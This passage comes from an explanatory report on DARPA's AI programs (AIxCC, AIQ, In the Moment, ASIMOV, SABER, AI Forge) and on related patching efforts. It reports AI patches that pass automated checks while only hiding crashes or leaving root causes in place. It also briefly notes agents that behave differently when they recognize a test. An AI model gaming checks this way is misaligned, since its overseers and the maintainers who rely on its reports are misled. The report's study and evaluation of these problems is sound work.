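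A more serious problem is that a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. In the researchers' tests, Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed, and experts who read them judged 20 to be wrong. For the minimal agent, the figure was 26 of 57. Some of the wrong patches hid the crash and left its cause in place, for example by capping the number of times a faulty loop could run. Others changed what the program did, and one made an image library produce the wrong colors at the edges of a picture. The most accurate of the high-scoring finalists did better, but 16% to 21% of their patches were still wrong. The easy checking that made the competition possible therefore works much better for flaws than for fixes, because a crashing input proves that a flaw exists but the absence of a crash does not prove that the program is fixed.

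### Adoption since the final

Four teams released their systems on the day of the announcement. The other three had done so by September 22, when DARPA released *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode on the competition, according to the episode's description on the podcast directory Poddtoppen. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that got their technology into software that critical infrastructure relies on.

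The systems' code is open, but they aren't easy to use because the finalists designed them for large cloud clusters, while a volunteer maintainer needs something that runs cheaply on one machine. Georgia Tech researchers have started a project called OSS-CRS to give the systems a common interface and let people combine them. Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the competition for DARPA, has been reporting the zero-days privately to maintainers. The number of fixes that maintainers accepted would be the best measure of the competition's practical value, but DARPA didn't report that number when it announced the results, and neither did Zhang and colleagues.

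A system that writes a patch in 45 minutes also does little to shorten the delay in installing it. According to CyberScoop, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health and human services, said at the announcement that hospitals take an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, partly because they can't shut their systems down.

By mid-2026, general-purpose models were finding flaws faster than maintainers could deal with them. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches for 500 open-source projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The coalition removes duplicates and groups the reports before they reach maintainers. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) describes a similar effort that OpenAI started,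 called Patch the Planet. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports on a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Given this volume of findings, AIxCC's emphasis on patches and on duplicate reports looks farsighted, though its accuracy penalty looks too lenient.

Newer models are much better at attacking systems. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking skills. Models have improved more slowly at repair. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six complex, serious vulnerabilities under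 varied conditions. Both models seldom fixed a flaw completely without also changing how the software behaved, and some of their patches passed the tests but didn't fix the root cause. The six cases were deliberately hard and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so current models may succeed more often. But the failures are the same kind that Zhang and colleagues found with models a year older.

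DefenseScoop has followed the military's interest in defensive agents more closely than it followed AIxCC. Lawrence's August 2026 story covered the Army's Project Griffin, whose agents would respond to intruders already on a network. AIxCC's systems work at an earlier stage, repairing flaws in code before an attacker uses them. The Army wants a record of every action Griffin's agents take, an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds. Administrators would also set how confident an agent must be before it takes a given step. Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, warned companies not to offer a cheap pilot and then run up the bill for model use.

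*Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and the technology company World Wide Technology in October to support the project. Army Cyber Command was meanwhile planning an entire network protection team made up of agents, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported. Sok also worried that enemies might attack the agents themselves. DARPA's SABER program studies this danger by attacking military AI systems.

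## Programs that measure and attack-test military AI

SABER is one of four DARPA programs that try to establish how far the armed forces can rely on AI. The others are AI Quantified, In the Moment and ASIMOV. The AI Cyber Challenge was easy to score because a crash proves a flaw. It is harder to check whether a model will handle unfamiliar problems or whether a drone has behaved ethically, so much of the work in these programs goes into deciding what to measure. DefenseScoop appears to have published no articles on any of the four, so outsiders have to rely on DARPA's documents, contractors' announcements and other news outlets.

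### AI Quantified: predicting what a model can do

DARPA invited proposals for AI Quantified (AIQ) in June 2024. Testers usually quiz AI systems as they would a person. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* argues that a model may answer differently when someone rewords the question, so a quiz score reveals little about real use. The program follows Turek's argument for engineering over trial and error. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, thinks "it all boils down to math" (DARPA, 2024) and looks there for the missing theory.

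The solicitation, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), includes an example of how poor measurement misleads. Later work found that the way testers scored answers had led researchers to believe that models suddenly acquire new abilities as they grow. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 60% to 90%, its chance of getting all five right rises from about 8% to 59%.

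DARPA divided the problem into three levels. At the first, researchers use a model's results on some test problems to predict its results on others. At the second, they predict how well it will do on a whole class of problems, such as logical reasoning. At the third, they start with a class of problems and predict which kind of model will handle it best. DARPA hopes researchers will eventually be able to make this last prediction before anyone trains the model.

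One of the mathematical tools that DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how quickly a function's output can change. A function f has this property if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y) for any two inputs x and y, where d is the distance between them and L is a constant. Suppose that f is a model's score on a problem and that L is 2. If the model scores 0.9 on one problem, it must score at least 0.8 on any problem at a distance of 0.05. If L were 200, the formula would allow any score. The values of L that researchers can prove for large neural networks tend to be far too high to be useful. It is also hard to define a distance that puts two problems close together only when they are about equally difficult for a model.

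DARPA's target for single problems is a prediction within 5% of the measured value. Evaluators can check this by holding back some of a model's results, using the theory to predict them from the rest, and comparing. But a theory could meet this target and still fall short of the program's goal of guaranteed performance, because an accurate forecast of an average score doesn't rule out a rare fatal failure, which a guarantee has to cover. A theory also succeeds if it correctly predicts that a model will score badly, which a commander would want to know.

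Some AIQ teams develop the theory and others test it on a large scale. DARPA barred any organization from doing both, which keeps researchers from evaluating their own work. The tests use Meta's Llama and at least one other open model, such as Microsoft's Phi-2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion. Results from these models may not apply to the agents of 2026, which can go wrong at any step of a long task.

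The program has two 18-month phases, and DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in January 2025. The research institute SRI International received its contract on May 15, 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a listing of federal awards. An 18-month phase starting that day would have ended in mid-November 2026, so the evaluation that closes the first phase has probably just happened or is about to. Kitware, a software company that also works on In the Moment and ASIMOV, has built test software for AIQ. Its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes tools that generate new test problems in text and images, including hard ones from outside a model's usual domain. Kitware planned to present the tools in December 2025 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

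### In the Moment: decisions with no right answer

AIQ assumes that a tester can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but In the Moment (ITM) deals with decisions on which experts disagree. When DARPA (2022) announced ITM in March 2022, six months before DefenseScoop opened, it pointed out that two experienced commanders in the same situation may choose differently. The program's first test case was battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first.

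Turek's 2024 journal article, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm, because an error rate means little when people don't agree on what counts as an error. The program tries to earn that trust by making algorithms decide as trusted people do. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology took on the job of working out which attributes distinguish one human decision-maker from another and how to measure them, according to DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work to understand how humans can develop* (2023). Other teams build algorithms that follow a given person's attributes, and an "alignment score" measures how closely an algorithm matches the person.

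If a helicopter has one seat for two casualties, one experienced medic might send the person with the worst wounds, and another might send the person most likely to survive the flight. An algorithm aligned with the second medic should favor the likely survivor in new cases too, including ones the medic never saw.

Turek also planned to test whether the score is meaningful. Defence Connect, an Australian trade site, reported that researchers would collect triage decisions from an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human professional. They would then show the decisions to several other triage professionals, without revealing who or what had made them, and ask those professionals which decision-maker they would delegate to.

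Hiding the source is a good precaution, since some professionals would reject any machine on principle and others might be too impressed by one. The baseline matters even more, because if professionals were as willing to delegate to it as to the aligned algorithm, alignment would have added nothing, however well the aligned algorithm did against the human. The key number in any published result is therefore the difference in professionals' willingness to delegate to the two algorithms. Even a large difference would show only that professionals prefer the aligned algorithm. They might prefer it because it shares their bad habits, and the test doesn't measure whether more patients would live.

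In 2023 DARPA planned to move from small units to mass-casualty events in the second phase, but it has since switched to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). Decisions in that field involve balancing the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. For instance, shutting down a hospital's server stops an intruder from reading records but also locks out the doctors. The change will show whether the method works in an unrelated field, but it drops mass-casualty triage, where shortages make the choices hardest.

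The program also changed managers. Shafto was running it by October 2024, when he and several contractors discussed it in DARPA's podcast *When should machines decide?* (2024). Early coverage of ITM is now out of date on both its manager and its second phase.

### ASIMOV and the dispute over scoring ethics

ITM measures an algorithm against particular people, while ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to develop a more general measure for autonomous weapons. It would assess the ethical difficulty of a military task and a system's readiness to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December and stressed that the program builds no weapons and designs no algorithms for them. The winners were CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. ASU News' *ASU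 researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reported that Arizona State University researchers share in the Australian university's work.

Each team is trying a different approach. CoVar proposed what it calls a "mathematics of ethics" and has an $8 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). According to Space Daily, CoVar represents a scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them, and derives a difficulty rating from it. Kitware (2024) won $3.9 million to measure how well a system's behavior fits military ethics, the laws of war and the commander's intent.

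DARPA also wants software that generates many increasingly difficult versions of a scenario. A tester might start with a military truck on an empty road, then put the truck beside a school, then give the drone conflicting sensor data about who is inside. A system that handled only the first version would get a low readiness rating.

The New Republic, an American political magazine, asked people outside DARPA about the program, including unsuccessful applicants. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejected its basic premise. He argued that an AI can practice a game like chess billions of times, but that ethics "isn't quantitative" and people develop moral character over a lifetime by making some poor decisions and learning from them. The magazine's reporter added that a machine has nothing to lose and feels no guilt.

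Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia who had applied for the contract, feared that soldiers using such systems would excuse a killing by saying "the computer told me to". He was also baffled that nobody was paying attention to the use of input data as evidence. Another philosopher, from a rejected team, objected that Raytheon would be working out the ethics of weapons that it makes. Asaro was less troubled, saying that contractors do this anyway.

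Timothy Klausutis, the program's manager, wasn't available to the magazine. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond who was then a visiting scholar at DARPA, came closest to replying. She said it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics, but she wasn't claiming that DARPA believed one could. Klausutis was also uncertain in DARPA's December announcement, saying "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" and calling the effort "wildly aspirational".

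If ASIMOV is an experiment on whether anyone can measure ethics, that is a fair answer to Asaro, because the program can test his objection and a failure would be informative. But Klausutis also said that ASIMOV would "minimally" lead the field toward consensus and "essential benchmarks", which assumes that useful benchmarks are possible. DARPA would need to state in advance what result would convince it that they aren't.

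DARPA has partly answered the question of whose ethics it would measure. It defines military operational values as the principles that guide military personnel in operations, and it treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the program. A high score would therefore mean that a system follows the military's rules, which is a narrower claim than saying it acts ethically. Some of those rules are also hard to score. The laws of war, for example, forbid an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but there is no formula for weighing one against the other.

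A benchmark could still be useful for rejecting systems. A drone that attacks the truck beside the school in a simulation has failed, regardless of one's views on moral philosophy. A pass is harder to interpret, because the next scenario may include something the testers didn't imagine. Davis's worry also becomes more serious if the program succeeds, since a soldier could then point to an official rating as well as to the computer.

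DARPA often gives several teams the same problem, so The New Republic was less convincing when it took the splitting of the money as a hint that DARPA's leaders expected a dead end. But the magazine talked to a critic with no stake in the program and to losing bidders, the kinds of sources missing from DefenseScoop's long pieces on DARPA. DARPA has promised to publish ASIMOV's work and open its tools to outside testing, so critics should eventually be able to try the benchmarks themselves.

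### SABER: testing systems under attack

AIQ tests performance on problems that researchers choose, but in war an enemy would choose some of them. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to find out how much an enemy's choices could harm the ground and air systems that the military may soon use.

Researchers have known for more than a decade that people can manipulate AI systems. Most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could examine the system's inner workings. An enemy may have neither advantage, so an attack that works in the laboratory could fail in the field. But an enemy may also combine several weaknesses that researchers have studied only one at a time, so the danger could be larger or smaller than laboratory results suggest. DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the operational security risks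 of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

Under SABER, a standing AI red team keeps its tools up to date and tries them in realistic exercises. It targets autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that have already been developed and that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase with four stages. The teams gather baselines and then experiment, and evaluators judge their techniques in repeated exercises. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the program, hopes the whole Pentagon will adopt the approach when it buys, tests and maintains AI systems.

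Repeating the exercises is important because developers update their models and attackers find new techniques, so a system that held up in one exercise may fail in the next. The exercises also test the red team. If the team finds no vulnerabilities, the system may be secure or the team may not be skilled enough, and a baseline helps to tell which.

Proposals for SABER were due on May 6, 2025, so the 24-month program can't finish before May 2027. Even then, the public may learn little, because a detailed list of weaknesses in a vehicle about to enter service would help an enemy, and DARPA will probably keep much of it secret. Reporters will have much less to check than they did with the AI Cyber Challenge, which could publish its scores and its competitors' code because maintainers would fix the flaws.

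Other trade outlets did report on the program. *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* (Sherman, 2025) appeared in Inside Defense on March 17, the day DARPA published its own feature, and dates the original announcement to January 29. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, ran *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* in its magazine.

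### The renamed office and AI Forge

DefenseScoop reported on May 26, 2026, that DARPA had renamed the office that runs AIQ and In the Moment. Its new name, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), first belonged to a 1960s DARPA office that helped found AI research and computer networking. Patrick Lincoln, the office's director, said in the agency's notice that the name reflected a focus on "first principles" (DARPA, 2026). DARPA renamed its Microsystems Technology Office the Multi X Office at the same time, to show that the office now works on whole systems as well as small components.

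Unlike the notice, DefenseScoop reported that under the second Trump administration, DARPA was adding faster deployment of AI, modular robotics and other in-demand technology to its long-term research. DefenseScoop didn't attribute this to an official, so it appears to be the reporter's own reading. It also reported that officials wanted to work with more startups and with the non-defense branches of corporations, such as agriculture or pharmaceuticals. Both points are useful to companies that hope to work with DARPA, but the article didn't name any AI program that had sped up or changed direction, so readers couldn't judge how far the shift had gone.

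Six days later, on June 1, DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, which they developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The White House had called for such a program in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. AI Forge will pay university teams to work on problems that eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies agreed on at a January 2026 workshop.

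The program's roadmap, DARPA's *AI Forge*, argues that companies leave certain problems in military AI "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them brings no quick profit. Military AI may have to work where mistakes kill people, act faster than a person can supervise, connect securely to old equipment and satisfy strict certification rules. The roadmap sets out 15 of these problems in three areas.

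Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does. Many current methods show only which input features were associated with a decision. DARPA wants evidence of what caused it, so that operators can predict how the model will behave under stress. The roadmap also warns that fluent but wrong explanations could make people trust a system too much. Research on control aims to keep AI systems doing what their operators intend and to let people correct them when they don't. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working under deliberate attack. Since developers can't vouch for all their training data, DARPA wants methods that limit the damage when some of it is bad.

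Several of the problems continue the earlier programs' work. DARPA wants attack tests with results credible enough for an official to base a certification on, which is close to SABER's aim. It also wants tests that predict performance in real use, as in AIQ. Capable agents can learn to recognize a test and behave differently in it, which gives DARPA a newer reason to distrust benchmarks.

The argument about markets is only partly convincing. Leading AI companies already study interpretability, control and robustness, because banks and hospitals also want systems they can understand and that resist attack. The case is stronger for needs that few commercial customers share, such as an agent that works across several levels of classified data without leaking any. DARPA acknowledges the overlap and says AI Forge will complement commercial work. But companies helped choose the problems they are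 said to neglect, and they will advise the program. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA invites them to "leverage the brainpower" of university researchers. Some of the public money may therefore pay for research the companies would have done anyway. The program's preference for open-source licenses reduces that problem, since anyone could use the results.

In its June request to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected projects to cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and to last up to a year. Nearly 130 responded. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, now administers the program, and the software company GovSignals runs its online platform. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. It limits the budget for a first-cycle project to $1.5 million. Each university could submit one idea, and the teams with the best ideas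 present them at a "Pitch Day" before the program's council makes its choice. GovSignals' *AI Forge* states that the first cycle has closed to applicants and that new cycles should open about every six months. DARPA appears not to have announced any awards yet.

The 12-month projects are short by DARPA's standards, which fits DefenseScoop's account of an agency in a hurry. But they are fundamental research, and a successful demonstration after a year would still be far from a system that soldiers use. DefenseScoop appears to have run no article on AI Forge. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, heard of it through *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reprinted a letter from Marge, the program's manager. The people who posted it hoped the program would get alignment research into government and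 military systems.
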